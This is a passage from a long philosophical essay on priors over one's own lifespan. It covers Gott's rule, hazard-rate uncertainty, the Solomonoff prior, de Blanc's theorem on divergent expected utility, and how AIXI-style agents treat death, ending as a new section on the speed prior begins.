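Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found a different weakness in the low prior. MacAskill's published argument assumes that perhaps a trillion trillion people will follow us. But people who call this a decisive time usually think so because humanity might not survive it. If we allow for that, the prior is the average of 1/N over the possible population sizes N, rather than 1 divided by the average population. Small populations raise this average the most. A 10 percent chance that the current 7.7 billion people are the last raises the prior of being among the million most influential people from now on to at least 1 in 77,000, compared with MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

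Mogensen is right about the average probability across possible futures, but nearly all of the probability he adds comes from futures in which few people follow us. Being among the most influential people is unsurprising in those futures because there are so few others. If one's position is random, the chance of being among the most influential people in a vast population is still as low as MacAskill said.

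Mogensen's 2019 paper gives a second doomsday argument, based on importance instead of birth rank. Suppose that 10 billion people live through the dangerous period and that nobody else is as important. They would be 10 percent of 100 billion people but only 0.01 percent of 100 trillion, so finding yourself among them favours the smaller total by a factor of a thousand. Mogensen thinks the self-indication assumption can't cancel this evidence, because it has already cancelled the evidence from your location. He argues that your importance adds to the evidence from your location, although your birth rank doesn't.

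His own example doesn't support this. All 10 billion important people are among the first 100 billion, whichever total is correct. Once you know you are among the first 100 billion, your chance of being important is one in ten either way, so discovering that you are important doesn't favour an early end. It would favour one only if the important people could just as easily have come late in a long history, the assumption Ord disputed.

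MacAskill has since become much less sceptical. In a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he had been informally comparing forecasts that assume our time is typical and broad trends will continue with forecasts based on how particular developments work. He said the second kind had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and progress in AI. He also thought the evidence about AI had become much stronger, and that the coming years were special because AI could grow from a tiny part of the economy to a large one only once.

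This is a sensible reason to change one's mind, but it fits badly with the original prior. Moving from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 requires a method that mistakes fewer than about 1 in 10,000 ordinary centuries for decisive ones. A few good forecasts can't show that a method is that reliable. Either the direct evidence about AI is extraordinarily strong, or the prior should not have been so low.

### Influence that others share or inherit

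A long-lived agent can save money in year 30 and spend it in year 3,000, but an early human has to leave it to someone else. MacAskill calculates that resources growing at 5 percent a year would be 17,000 times as large after 200 years. The people who inherit them will also know more. He thinks a well-meaning European in 1600, who had no idea of population ethics or of how long humanity might last, should have passed resources on to us. If so, being early gave that person little direct influence. But passing resources on works only if the heirs share the giver's aims, and a Victorian who cared about Victorian values might have done better to spend the money at once.

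Shulman answered that early efforts can also be unusually effective because so few people are making them. Founding a new field does more good per person than enlarging an established one by 1 percent. Mogensen added that past people shaped the knowledge, goals and opportunities of everyone after them. He also argued that past people look less influential than us partly because MacAskill's definition leaves out what they achieved by investing.

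Other people can also eliminate an early person's influence. If one generation fixes its values permanently, later generations lose the chance to choose, and so does anyone who was saving resources for them. Even during a decisive period, one person's efforts may have little effect among those of billions of others. Mogensen leans towards avoiding his second doomsday argument this way, because we may have little more power over humanity's survival than a herd of triceratops had over the asteroid. This reply doesn't work for an agent deciding whether to take a life-extending drug, since the agent does have power over its own future.

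## Estimating a lifespan from the time already survived

An agent deciding whether to take a life-extending drug needs some idea of how long it will live without one. Even if it knows nothing about its own biology, it knows how long it has lasted so far. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a rule that turns this one number into a forecast. Something that has lasted a years will last at least t years more with probability

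a/(a + t)

If we observe something at a uniformly random point in its lifespan, it has an even chance of reaching twice its present age and a one in three chance of reaching three times that age. There is also a 95 percent chance that its remaining lifespan is between 1/39 of its present age and 39 times that age.

Gott had the idea at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old, and gave it an even chance of standing for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. On the day the rule appeared in print, he found 44 plays and musicals running in New York and asked the theatres how long each had been open. *Space Longevity* lists some of the results: *Marisol* had been open for 7 days and closed 10 days later, while *Cats* had been open for 3,885 days and ran for another 2,663. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) reports that 42 of the 44 shows had closed by 2016, all within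 their 95 percent ranges. The rule did about as well with 313 world leaders, 94 percent of whom left power within their ranges.

### Deriving the rule

Gott usually argues for the rule by assuming that the present is a random moment in a thing's existence. The fraction of its lifespan that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from zero to one. A thing that is a years old will last at least t more years exactly when that fraction is at most a/(a + t), which has probability a/(a + t).

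It is suspicious that no prior over lifespans appears anywhere in this argument. Gott later accepted a longer derivation that includes one. It begins by giving equal weight to every order of magnitude, so that a lifespan between 10 and 100 years is as likely as one between a billion and ten billion. The probability density of a total lifespan T is then proportional to 1/T. The random-position assumption contributes another factor of 1/T, because any particular age is a smaller part of a longer life. Multiplying the two gives

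density of T ∝ 1/T × 1/T = 1/T², for T of at least a

The area under 1/T² beyond a is 1/a, and the area beyond a + t is 1/(a + t). Dividing the second by the first gives a/(a + t), which is Gott's rule.

An agent that rejects the random-position assumption has only the first factor. Its age rules out lifespans shorter than a, and the density of the rest is still proportional to 1/T. But the area under 1/T is about 2.3 between 30 and 300 years, and the same for every tenfold range after that, so the total area is infinite. The agent therefore can't scale the total to one to get probabilities. It could set a maximum lifespan, but its forecasts would then depend on the maximum it chose. A thirty-year-old agent would have a 47 percent chance of reaching a million years if the maximum were ten billion years, and a 95 percent chance if it were 10^100 years.

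A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* made a similar point, that a prior over the number of people who exist has to fall faster than 1/N overall to add up to one, and faster than 1/N² for the expected number to be finite. Gott's 1/T² posterior falls fast enough to add up to one but not quite fast enough to have a finite mean, so the expected lifespan under his rule is infinite. Assuming a random position gave the agent in year 30 a finite expected lifespan only because the agent's prior added up to one. A prior proportional to 1/T doesn't, and the same assumption leaves its expected lifespan infinite.

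The best reason for using the 1/T prior comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Monton and Kierland (2006) explain it in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* with the example of a park visitor who knows nothing about geysers. A stopwatch beside each geyser shows how long it has been erupting. If the visitor finds she has misread years as minutes, she should keep the numbers in her forecast and change only the units, because she has no idea which timescale is normal for geysers. Only the 1/T prior treats every timescale alike in this way.

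### Dogs, shows and geysers

*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) rejects both derivations. Caves agrees that a thing of unknown age is equally likely to be anywhere in its lifespan. But he argues that once you know its age, you should remove lifespans shorter than that from your prior and change nothing else. The early-agent objection treats year 30 the same way.

On his account, the derivation from the 1/T prior leaves out the fact that long-lasting things are easier to come across. In a city where equal numbers of one-week and ten-week shows open every week, ten-week shows outnumber one-week shows by ten to one on any given night. Only a tenth of the ten-week shows are in their first week, so first-week shows are evenly split between the two kinds. If you walk into a theatre and learn that the show has just opened, a long run is therefore as likely as a short one,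 just as it is among all the shows that open in the city. Gott's calculation includes the 1/10 chance of finding a ten-week show in its first week but omits the factor of ten for how much easier such shows are to come across.

To test Gott's rule, Caves compiled a list in 1999 of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. Six were more than ten years old, and he offered Gott a bet on each of these. Gott would win $2,000 if the dog lived to twice its age and lose $1,000 if it did not. By Gott's rule, the six bets together would earn him $3,000 on average. Gott declined, partly on the grounds that his rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole list. All six dogs had died by the middle of 2008, before reaching twice their 1999 ages, so Caves would have won every bet.

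Gott was right about what his rule covers. Ord shows that if you predict once a year, for every member of a population, that they will live as long again as they already have, your predictions will be too high exactly as often as too low. This works for any pattern of lifespans, but only because the predictions are usually too low for the young and too high for the old. The New York shows were also a mixture of ages, so their record is weak evidence that the rule works for a show, or an agent, whose age you know.

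Monton and Kierland defend Gott's rule by suggesting that the 1/T prior might describe only the geysers that are now shooting, and so already include the extra weight on long eruptions. This is mathematically possible, as Caves himself shows. A 1/T² prior over all phenomena becomes a 1/T prior over those in progress, and Gott's rule follows. Caves thinks the 1/T² prior is reasonable only for something with no identifiable timescale. Monton and Kierland think it is often roughly right, but they concede that rationality doesn't determine which group of geysers the prior should describe.

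Monton and Kierland's defence helps much less with an agent's own life. In another of their examples, tourists know that all geysers shoot either for an hour or for years, but not which. A bus takes them to see one start, and they watch it for a few minutes. They learn nothing about which hypothesis is true, because they would have seen those minutes in either case. Monton and Kierland say the answer would be different if the bus had merely happened to pass a geyser that had just started. An agent that has kept track of its life from the beginning is like the tourists who came for the start, so the example supports the early-agent objection.

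### A thirty-year-old with a life table

For a person, age is rarely the only evidence. Richmond and Roehner (2015), in *Predictive implications of Gompertz's law*, report that the human death rate doubles about every ten years after 35. If the doubling continued, it would reach 1,000 deaths a year per thousand people at about 120. Working back from there, and extending the doubling down to 30, gives a rough life table to compare with Gott's rule:

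| A thirty-year-old will | Gott's rule | Death rate doubling every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| die within a year | 1 in 31 | about 1 in 500 |
| reach 60 | 1 in 2 | about 82 percent |
| reach 90 | 1 in 3 | about 17 percent |
| reach 120 | 1 in 4 | less than 1 in a million |

The rule underestimates people's chances of surviving the next few decades and greatly overestimates their chances of surviving much longer. Caves imagines a baseball fan who uses it to tell the parents of a one-month-old that their baby has a 2.5 percent chance of dying before tomorrow's game, and to tell a sixty-year-old that he has a 50 percent chance of living to 120. After infancy, the longer people have lived, the fewer years they can expect to have left, but the rule implies the opposite.

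The life table should be preferred to an estimate based only on the time already survived, because it summarises millions of lives. Ord notes that after so much evidence about how people die, one more person's survival to a given age hardly changes the estimate. That person's age would be very informative to somebody who knew of no other humans.

Richmond and Roehner find too few survivors past age 106 to test their law there. *Human life is unlimited* (2017) finds that a constant death rate fits the lifespans of people who lived past 110. Under that model, human life has no upper limit, but surviving far past 110 is very unlikely. If half of those alive died each year, someone aged 110 would have about one chance in 10^30 of reaching 210. A fixed limit near 120 would therefore make almost no difference to expected lifespan.

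A life table also covers only people who had no way to stop ageing. An agent that assigns a one-in-a-million probability to living ten billion years is considering the possibility that the table doesn't apply to it. It would expect to find millions of ordinary deaths whether or not the table applies to it, so looking up the figures doesn't remove the ten thousand years that this possibility adds to its expected lifespan.

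### When the yearly risk is unknown

The life table works through the *hazard rate*, the rate of dying at a given age among those who have reached it. If the hazard rate is the same at every age, survival is exponential:

S(t) = e^(−λt)

where λ is the hazard rate per year. At 1 percent a year, half of all lives last more than 69 years, a quarter last more than 138, and about one in 22,000 lasts a thousand. An agent that knows its hazard is constant, and knows its value, learns nothing about its future from having survived.

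An agent that doesn't know the value should average over the possibilities. The evolutionary theorist Sozou worked out the result in 1998 for an exponential prior, which gives each hazard rate λ a density of ke^(−kλ). This makes low rates more likely than high ones, with an average of 1/k. The chance of surviving t years is then

S(t) = ∫ ke^(−kλ) × e^(−λt) dλ = k ∫ e^(−(k+t)λ) dλ = k/(k + t)

where the integrals run over all hazard rates from zero upwards. If k is 100 years, the average hazard is again 1 percent. But now one life in 11 lasts a thousand years, and about one in a hundred million lasts ten billion. Nearly all of these long lives have hazard rates far below the average.

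Each year of survival is now evidence for a low rate. After *a* years, the same calculation gives a chance of (k + a)/(k + a + t) of surviving t more. For an agent in year 30 with k = 100, that is 130/(130 + t). Once the agent's age is much greater than k, this is almost exactly Gott's rule, reached without treating the present as a random moment. For long lives, the density of T under this prior also falls as 1/T², as Caves says the rule requires, so an unknown constant hazard is a good reason to adopt such a prior.

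The expected lifespan is infinite again, because k/(k + t) falls only as fast as 1/t. Ord finds the same tail if every hazard between zero and some maximum is equally likely. But if the hazard rises in proportion to age and the agent is unsure only how steeply it rises, his formula gives a tail of 1/t², and the expected lifespan is finite. If the hazard grows exponentially, as it does in people, the heavy tail disappears.

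The infinite expectation also disappears if the agent is certain that its hazard can't fall below some positive minimum. If the agent with k = 100 adds a permanent risk of one in a million a year, its expected lifespan at birth drops from infinity to about 860 years. Even a permanent risk of one in 10^100 a year brings it down to about 22,500 years. A tiny minimum is therefore enough to make the expectation finite, but only if the agent is certain of it. If the agent gives even one chance in a trillion to there being no minimum, its expected lifespan is infinite again.

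### What a distant year is worth

Sozou was explaining why people and animals value delayed rewards less. According to *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018), if you have a 60 percent chance of receiving a reward, you should value it at 60 percent of what it would be worth for certain. The agent should therefore weight each future year by the survival function, which gives the probability of living to that year. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that this involves no impatience, because the agent would value a distant year fully if it were sure of living to see it.

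A good day in year 1,000 has a weight of one in 22,000 if the hazard is known to be 1 percent, and one in 11 if the hazard is uncertain. From there, doubling the distance roughly halves the uncertain weight but squares the known one, so the ratio between them grows enormously. Under the uncertain hazard, the years from 10^49 to 10^50 together count for about 230 full years of life, and so do those from 10^50 to 10^51. Ord warns that an expectation like this depends entirely on durations far beyond any data, where some process missing from the model might cut life short.

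People who study this pattern, called hyperbolic discounting, often associate it with changes of mind. But uncertainty about the hazard doesn't cause such changes if the agent updates on its own survival. Suppose k is 10, and a newborn agent chooses between 100 good days in year 30 and 160 in year 50. The weights are 1/4 and 1/6, so the options are worth 25 and about 27 days, and it chooses the later one. If it reaches year 30, updating on its survival has raised k to 40, and the later days are worth 160 × 40/60, or about 107, so it keeps to its plan. It would switch only if it failed to update and used k = 10 again, which would make the later days worth about 53.

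The economist Martin Weitzman found in 1998 that uncertainty about the right discount rate has the same effect on public projects, so distant benefits should get more weight than the average rate gives them. This correction is useful for a dam or a forest, but it worsens the problem of very long lives for an agent that may live for 10^50 years.

### A yearly risk of one in N

The commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* who doubted the 3↑↑↑3-year spaceship relied on the relation between yearly risk and lifespan. If a ship has the same chance p of breaking down every year, it lasts N years with probability (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN). For the ship to have an even chance of lasting N years, p has to be about 0.7/N.

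If a fleet of ships runs for a combined 3N years without a breakdown, its engineers can reject a yearly breakdown risk of 1/N or more per ship with about 95 percent confidence. If N is ten billion, a million ships could complete the test in 30,000 years. If N is 3↑↑3, the same fleet would need about 23 million years, and if N is 3↑↑↑3, no physically possible test would be long enough. Even the possible tests assume that old ships are as reliable as new ones, but a million ships could all run for 30,000 years without a breakdown and then wear out in year 40,000.

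The commenter also considered the claim that the universe will last another 3↑↑↑3 years. To establish that, physicists would have to measure quantities such as the half-life of the proton to a precision of about one part in 3↑↑↑3. The commenter concluded that both claims have a prior probability of roughly 1 in 3↑↑↑3.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the difficulty of testing. Nobody can find out whether the number of grains of sand on Earth was odd at noon ten thousand years ago, but the probability that it was odd is still one half. If the agent can't test whether its hazard is below 1/N, it has to keep the initial probability it gave to that possibility, which may or may not be tiny.

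The commenter's figure follows from some priors. Under Sozou's exponential prior, the chance that the hazard is below 1/N is about k/N when N is large. But this prior gives an infinite expected lifespan, so the commenter would need one under which that chance falls faster as N grows.

Engineering offers a better reason for one. A ship can fail in many ways, and a long life requires every one of them to be extremely unlikely. Suppose there are ten independent causes of failure, each with its own unknown hazard averaging 1 in 1,000 a year. The average total is still 1 percent, but the survival function is now

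S(t) = (1,000/(1,000 + t))^10

The chance of lasting ten billion years falls from one in a hundred million to about one in 10^70, and the expected lifespan is 111 years. Two independent causes would be enough to make the expected lifespan finite. This supports a low prior for bodies as well as ships. An agent that avoids both cancer and accidents can still be killed by the death of its star.

The weak point is the assumption that the risks are independent. A technology that repaired any damage, or kept copies of the agent in many places, could reduce most of them at once. Some hazards may also be exactly zero. Physicists who think that a conservation law forbids a particle to decay believe this because the law fits everything else they know, not because they have measured an enormous half-life. Such a law rules out decay over 3↑↑↑3 years as firmly as over ten. If an agent assigns a probability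 of one in a trillion to a cause that removes all of its risks together, its survival function never falls below one in a trillion, however many separate risks it would otherwise face.

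## What the Solomonoff prior says about long lives

The one-in-a-trillion chance that a single cause removes all of an agent's risks was made up, like most of the priors so far. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a rule for setting priors. It assigns a probability to every pattern a computer can print, based only on the lengths of the programs that print it. An agent that knew nothing about ageing or accidents could use it to assign probabilities to lifespans of 100, 10^50 or 3↑↑↑3 years.

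### Programs written by coin tosses

Take a universal machine, which is a computer that can imitate any other computer. It reads 0s and 1s from a tape and prints 0s and 1s, and it can't erase anything it has printed. Now fill the tape by tossing a fair coin. The *Solomonoff prior* of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x. A particular program of ℓ bits turns up at the start of the tape with probability 2^−ℓ, so

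M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

where the sum runs over every program p that makes the machine print x, cut off at the last bit the machine has to read. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives an example in the programming language Python. Printing zeros forever takes two short lines. Printing ten zeros and then ones forever takes a counter and a second loop. After ten zeros, the prior therefore favours another zero.

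Short programs must eventually be more probable than very long ones under any prior, because at most a thousand programs can each have a probability of one in a thousand or more. This partly justifies favouring short programs, but it doesn't require halving the probability for each extra bit, and a prior could favour longer programs up to any chosen length. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, doubts that simplicity is what makes the method work. The method's predictions converge on the right ones because it gives some weight to every pattern a computer can generate, and other weightings do that too.

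The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a number n, written K(n), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints n and stops. To apply this to lifespans, we can represent a life as a doctor's record, with a 1 for each year the agent is alive and a 0 for each year after its death. A 100-year life is a hundred 1s followed by endless 0s. A program that prints the record of an n-year life needs n and a few fixed instructions, so the life has a prior of 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor.

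### Lengths that are easy to describe

Most large numbers have no short description. There are fewer than 2^322 programs shorter than 322 bits, but 2^332 whole numbers below 2^332, which is about 10^100. So fewer than one in a thousand of those numbers has a program that short, and specifying a typical hundred-digit number of years takes around 332 bits or more. If a program for 3↑↑↑3 takes 100 bits, which is a guess, then the Solomonoff prior makes a life of 3↑↑↑3 years about 10^70 times as probable as a life of a typical hundred-digit number of years.

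A hypothesis must also describe whatever keeps the agent alive, but that description needn't get longer as the lifespan does, just as the mugger's magic took no more bits to describe when he threatened more people.

The comparison is between single lengths, and it doesn't rule out lives of around 10^100 years. A program can give the number of digits cheaply and leave the digits themselves to the coin. The information theorist Peter Elias devised a code for whole numbers that works much like this. If every lifespan has a probability of 2^−(length of its code), the chance of living at least t years is roughly 1/log₂ t:

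| Lifespan of at least | Chance under Elias's code | Chance if S(t) = 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 7 | 1 in 100 |
| 10^10 years | 1 in 33 | 1 in 10^10 |
| 10^100 years | 1 in 300 | 1 in 10^100 |
| 3↑↑4 years | about 1 in 10^13 | 1 in 3↑↑4 |

The Solomonoff prior has an even heavier tail than the prior from Elias's code. Under Elias's code, the chance of living 3↑↑5 years is one in a number with trillions of digits. But if a 100-bit program can compute 3↑↑5, the Solomonoff prior gives that lifespan a probability of at least about 10^−30, ignoring the constant factor.

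The same argument shows that S(t), the chance of living at least t years, eventually stays above any computable function f(t) that falls steadily to zero, however slowly. For each whole number k, let n_k be the first year in which f is below 2^−k. Given k, a program with a fixed set of instructions can find n_k by checking one year after another. Describing k takes at most about 2 log₂ k bits, so a life of n_k years has a prior of at least c/k², for some positive constant c. For any year t from n_k up to n_(k+1), f(t) is therefore below 2^−k, while S(t) is at least c/(k + 1)², the minimum prior of a life of n_(k+1) years. For large k, c/(k + 1)² is far bigger than 2^−k.

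Since 1/t is one such function, the expected lifespan is infinite. The longest lives would not dominate if each tenfold increase in lifespan cut the agent's chance of surviving that long by more than a factor of ten. Under the Solomonoff prior, the average cut per tenfold increase is arbitrarily small over a long enough range of lifespans.

Including endless lives makes the tail heavier still. The program for an endless record of 1s doesn't have to specify a lifespan, so it is shorter than nearly all the programs for finite lives, and S(t) never falls below that program's share of the prior probability. After n years of 1s, the chance that the next entry is a 0 is about 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor. This chance shrinks as the record grows, but unevenly. It is much higher after 2^100 years than after a typical number of years close to that, because "live 2^100 years and then die" is a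 short program. No known creature's risk of death depends on how simply its age can be described, so the prior is a poor guide until other evidence corrects it.

Nobody can calculate these odds exactly. Finding the shortest program for a lifespan requires running the candidates, and some of them run for a very long time without printing anything and may never finish. Running more programs for longer gives estimates that eventually approach the true odds. But Sterkenburg notes that a later prediction needn't be more accurate than an earlier one, so the agent can never tell how close its estimate is.

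### De Blanc's theorem

The heavy tail is harmless if the agent only wants to predict what it will see. As *Pascal's Muggle* explains, no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1, so a hypothesis with a tiny weight can change a prediction only by a tiny amount. But there is no similar limit on how many years of life a hypothesis can predict.

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that expected utility breaks down as a result. The theorem has three assumptions:

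- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits what it has observed.
- Some computable formula gives a positive lower bound for each of these probabilities, although the probabilities themselves needn't be computable.
- The agent's utility function has no ceiling (or no floor), and some computable function without limit stays below it in size.

Under these assumptions, the sum that defines the expected utility of an untried action doesn't converge. The 2007 version covers an agent that asks its environment a single question. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends it to an agent that repeatedly acts and perceives, and whose utility depends on everything it perceives. An agent that values each year it experiences fits the 2009 version.

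The proof for such an agent starts by numbering all the programs. Let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs prints before stopping. B grows erratically, but it overtakes every computable function infinitely often. If some computable function F always stayed above B, one could write a program that looks up its own number p and prints F(p). B(p) would then be at least F(p), a contradiction.

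We can turn the program that prints B(j) into an environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far and then keeps the agent alive for B(j) more years, whatever it does. This conversion is mechanical, so for some computable function q, the environment has a probability of at least 1/q(j). Since B(j) exceeds q(j) for infinitely many j, infinitely many environments each add at least one year to the expected number of years, which is therefore infinite.

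The expected lifespan is infinite for every policy, so the agent has no reason to prefer a life-extending drug to poison. Subtracting the years common to both choices doesn't obviously help, because some environments grant B(j) years only to agents that take the drug, and others grant them only to agents that take the poison.

The heavy tail alone makes the expected lifespan infinite. De Blanc's theorem extends the problem to measures of value that grow more slowly than lifespan. For example, an agent might value a life only by the height of the tower of 10s that expresses its length. This measure protected the agent from Omega's first series of offers, but it is computable and unbounded, so its expected value is also infinite. A computable utility function has finite expectations for every action only if it is bounded.

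Besides a bounded utility function, de Blanc suggests considering fewer environments, valuing something other than one's own perceptions, or using a utility function that no computer can evaluate. His example of such a function values a history by its Kolmogorov complexity, so 3↑↑↑3 identical years would be worth hardly more than a few.

### Death as missing probability

AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It calculates that expectation using a version of the Solomonoff prior that covers environments which respond to its actions. De Blanc's theorem does not apply to AIXI because it discounts later rewards so steeply that even an endless life has a limited total value.

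The doctor's record contains 0s after the agent's death, but the agent's own stream of observations stops. The Solomonoff prior can represent this too, because some programs print a history and then compute forever without printing again. Suppose that, of the weight on programs that fit the history so far, 60 percent belongs to programs that print a 0 next, 30 percent to programs that print a 1, and 10 percent to programs that never print again. The probabilities for the next symbol then add up to 90 percent. A function whose probabilities can add up to less than 100 percent in this way is called a *semimeasure*.

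In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing 10 percent as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. An agent that gets no further observations can't act again, which is a reasonable definition of death. They prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as if death were a state in which it receives zero reward forever.

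This makes its attitude to death depend on an arbitrary choice of reward scale, even though subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, zero is the worst possible result, and an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death whenever some other action has positive value. If the same rewards are shifted below zero, death becomes the best result, and the agent will seek it.

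Martin and colleagues also show that the longer AIXI survives, the more confident it becomes that it will keep surviving. Suppose its true environment carries a 10 percent risk of death at every step. AIXI also considers a safe environment that is identical except for having no such risk. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment against the safe one by 0.9, so after 100 steps those odds have fallen by a factor of about 38,000. In the limit, its estimate of the chance of dying on its present course goes to zero, whatever the real risk.

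Martin and colleagues call this counterintuitive and attribute it to a selection effect, since AIXI can never observe its own death. But a doctor with the same prior who watched the agent survive 100 steps would change her odds in the same way. So the updating is sound, much like lowering one's estimate of an unknown yearly risk of death with every birthday. Unlike the agent, though, the doctor can correct herself if the agent dies.

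The agent becomes confident only that it will survive the kinds of actions it has tried. In one example, AIXI can stay where it is or make a fatal jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so it learns nothing about the cliff from surviving and can keep believing that jumping would kill it. An agent comes to think it is immortal only if it takes risks and survives them.

Hutter has since questioned this interpretation. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that they are "not aware of strong arguments" that the missing probability tends to match a chance of death. The prior includes programs that stop producing output, because no algorithm can filter them all out, and stopping may be only a failure to predict. On this view, the missing 10 percent represents ignorance. The chance of a 0 is between 60 and 70 percent, and the agent has no basis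 for narrowing that range.

Wyeth and Hutter consider an agent that handles such ignorance by assuming the worst. If the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, so this agent behaves like one that treats the gap as death. If the lowest reward is above zero, the two agents can choose differently. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the lowest reward is 1. A safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky action gives 2, but half the time the risky action ends the interaction before giving its reward. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if the gap is death, but 4/3 if the gap is ignorance, because the worst continuation still gives 1 at every step. The agent that assumes the worst therefore takes a risk that the other agent refuses. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge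 that ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism.

The older reading is still in use. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the same two researchers wrote a few months earlier, attributes the gap to the possibility that the interaction ends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) likewise treats it as the chance that the string of observations ends.

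A third option is to remove the gap by rescaling the predictions until they add up to one, as Solomonoff's own method does. This turns 60 and 30 percent into about 67 and 33. The agent then can't die unless something else in the model represents death. In *Realism about the external world* (2026), McQueen and Müller debate a theory that takes such rescaled predictions as the basic law of what happens to an observer. In that theory, every state of an observer leads to another. Müller, who defends the theory, concludes in *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) that switching off a computer simulation does not generally end the lives of the people in it. McQueen objects that the theory doesn't make clear what an observer is or how the probabilities apply to one.

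So the same 10 percent can be interpreted as a chance of death, a gap in the agent's knowledge, or nothing at all. Sterkenburg makes a more basic objection to interpreting it as death. If a binary sequence can encode anything one might want to predict, it can also encode the end of the world, so the missing probability doesn't need to represent it. This seems right, and the doctor's record similarly encodes the end of a single life. An agent that wants to know how long it will live can predict that record, and the heavy tail remains however the agent treats the missing probability.

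### The cost of saying when one is

Describing a whole world isn't enough to predict one agent's observations, because the world contains many observers at many times. Wei Dai proposed in the late 1990s that a hypothesis should also specify which observer one is and at what moment, and that these extra bits should lower its prior weight at the same rate as the bits describing the world. The proposal is called UDASSA, which combines "universal distribution", another name for the Solomonoff prior, with "absolute self-selection assumption". McQueen and Müller use a similar construction, in which a computable "pointer" tracks the observer through a computable world.

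For a single life, the rule is roughly

P(life of N years, now in year t) ≈ 2^−K(N) × 2^−K(t | N)

where K(t | N) is the number of bits it takes to specify t for a program that already has N. A typical t costs about log₂ t bits, which is 5 bits for year 30 and 33 bits for a year around the ten billionth. The true cost is a little higher, because the program also has to mark where the number ends. Elias's code takes 9 bits for year 30 and 44 for year 10^10.

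Specifying year 30 takes about nine bits whether the life lasts 100 years or ten billion, since the program can count from the beginning. An agent that learns it is in year 30 therefore multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by about 1/512, and its odds between them don't change. UDASSA gives the same result as the early-agent objection here, although it does assign a probability to being at one moment rather than another.

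The Solomonoff prior differs sharply from random sampling for an agent that has lost track of its age. If the agent knows it has a ten-billion-year life and treats the present as a random moment, it has about one chance in 80 million of being in its first 127 years. If it uses Elias's code instead, it should be about 90 percent sure that it is that young, and should put more than half of its belief on year 1. Some late years also have short descriptions, such as "the last year" and "year 10^9", so the Solomonoff prior would favour them over the years around them.

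One clear advantage of the rule is that a long life gains little probability from containing more moments. Under the self-indication assumption, those extra moments made an agent with amnesia 99 percent sure of a ten-billion-year life that had a prior of one in a million. With Elias's code, the combined weight of all the moments in a life can't exceed one. It is 0.86 for a 100-year life and 0.97 for a ten-billion-year life, so the agent's belief in the long life rises only to 1.1 in a million. The calculation works even if the life is endless.

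A serious philosophical objection to the rule is that it favours some observers over others who have exactly the same experiences, merely because their location is easier to describe. If the weights also measure how much a moment matters, as some supporters think, then pain in year 10^9 is worse than the same pain a few years later, and it is hard to see why a round number should make pain worse. Adding up the many different ways of pointing to an observer could weaken this preference, but it would also give more weight to worlds with more people like you. That brings back the presumptuous philosopher problem, in which someone settles questions of physics by counting people.

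The rule also may not imply any of this. The calculation assumes, without proof, that the shortest program for your observations has one part that generates a world and another that finds you in it. A shorter program might use the same bits for both, for instance by treating the code for the laws of physics as a set of coordinates, which would make whoever lives at those coordinates unusually probable. Even if the program has two parts, the shortest way to find someone might be by date, by position in space or by some feature of their brain, and each would favour different moments. A single particle should also be much easier to locate than a person, so anyone using the rule needs to explain why you are a person. Dai himself has since rejected the proposal.

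### The choice of machine

All of these bit counts depend on the choice of universal machine. The standard defence is the *invariance theorem*. Any universal machine can simulate any other by running a suitable program, so switching machines changes a number's Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of that program, which is the same for every number.

The constant can be large. If it is 1,000 bits, switching machines can change a probability by a factor of 2^1000, or about 10^301. Sterkenburg stresses that for any given sequence the difference between two machines can be as large as you like. One machine might have a one-bit instruction for "live ten billion years" and need a thousand bits for "live 100 years", and another might do the reverse. Neth makes the same point about the string of zeros. On a "gruesome" machine, the shortest program whose output begins with ten zeros continues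 with ones, so an agent that uses this machine will expect a one after ten zeros.

The guarantees of Solomonoff induction hold equally for every universal machine, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one. Most people would choose something like Python and call it natural, which is sensible in practice.

Defenders reply that the choice of machine stops mattering as evidence accumulates, because the predictions of different Solomonoff priors converge. Neth objects that only the uncomputable priors are sure to converge, and nobody can use those. The computable approximations that someone could use don't always converge. Sterkenburg adds that for any computable method, one can choose a machine on which it counts as an approximation. An insurer with an ordinary life table could therefore claim to be approximating the Solomonoff prior.

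Convergence, even if it happened, would be of little help to an agent that has to decide early. Two doctors with different machines might agree after a long enough record that the next entry will almost certainly be a 1. But an agent deciding in year 30 has only thirty entries, which hardly change the relative odds it assigns to different very long lifespans.

The heavy tail, however, remains on every universal machine. A constant factor can make S(t) overtake 1/t later, but can't stop it from doing so, and de Blanc's theorem requires only a computable lower bound on the probabilities, which every universal machine provides. Even if an agent picks a machine on which it takes a million bits to describe a ten-billion-year life, its expected lifespan will still be infinite.

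## What the speed prior says about long lives

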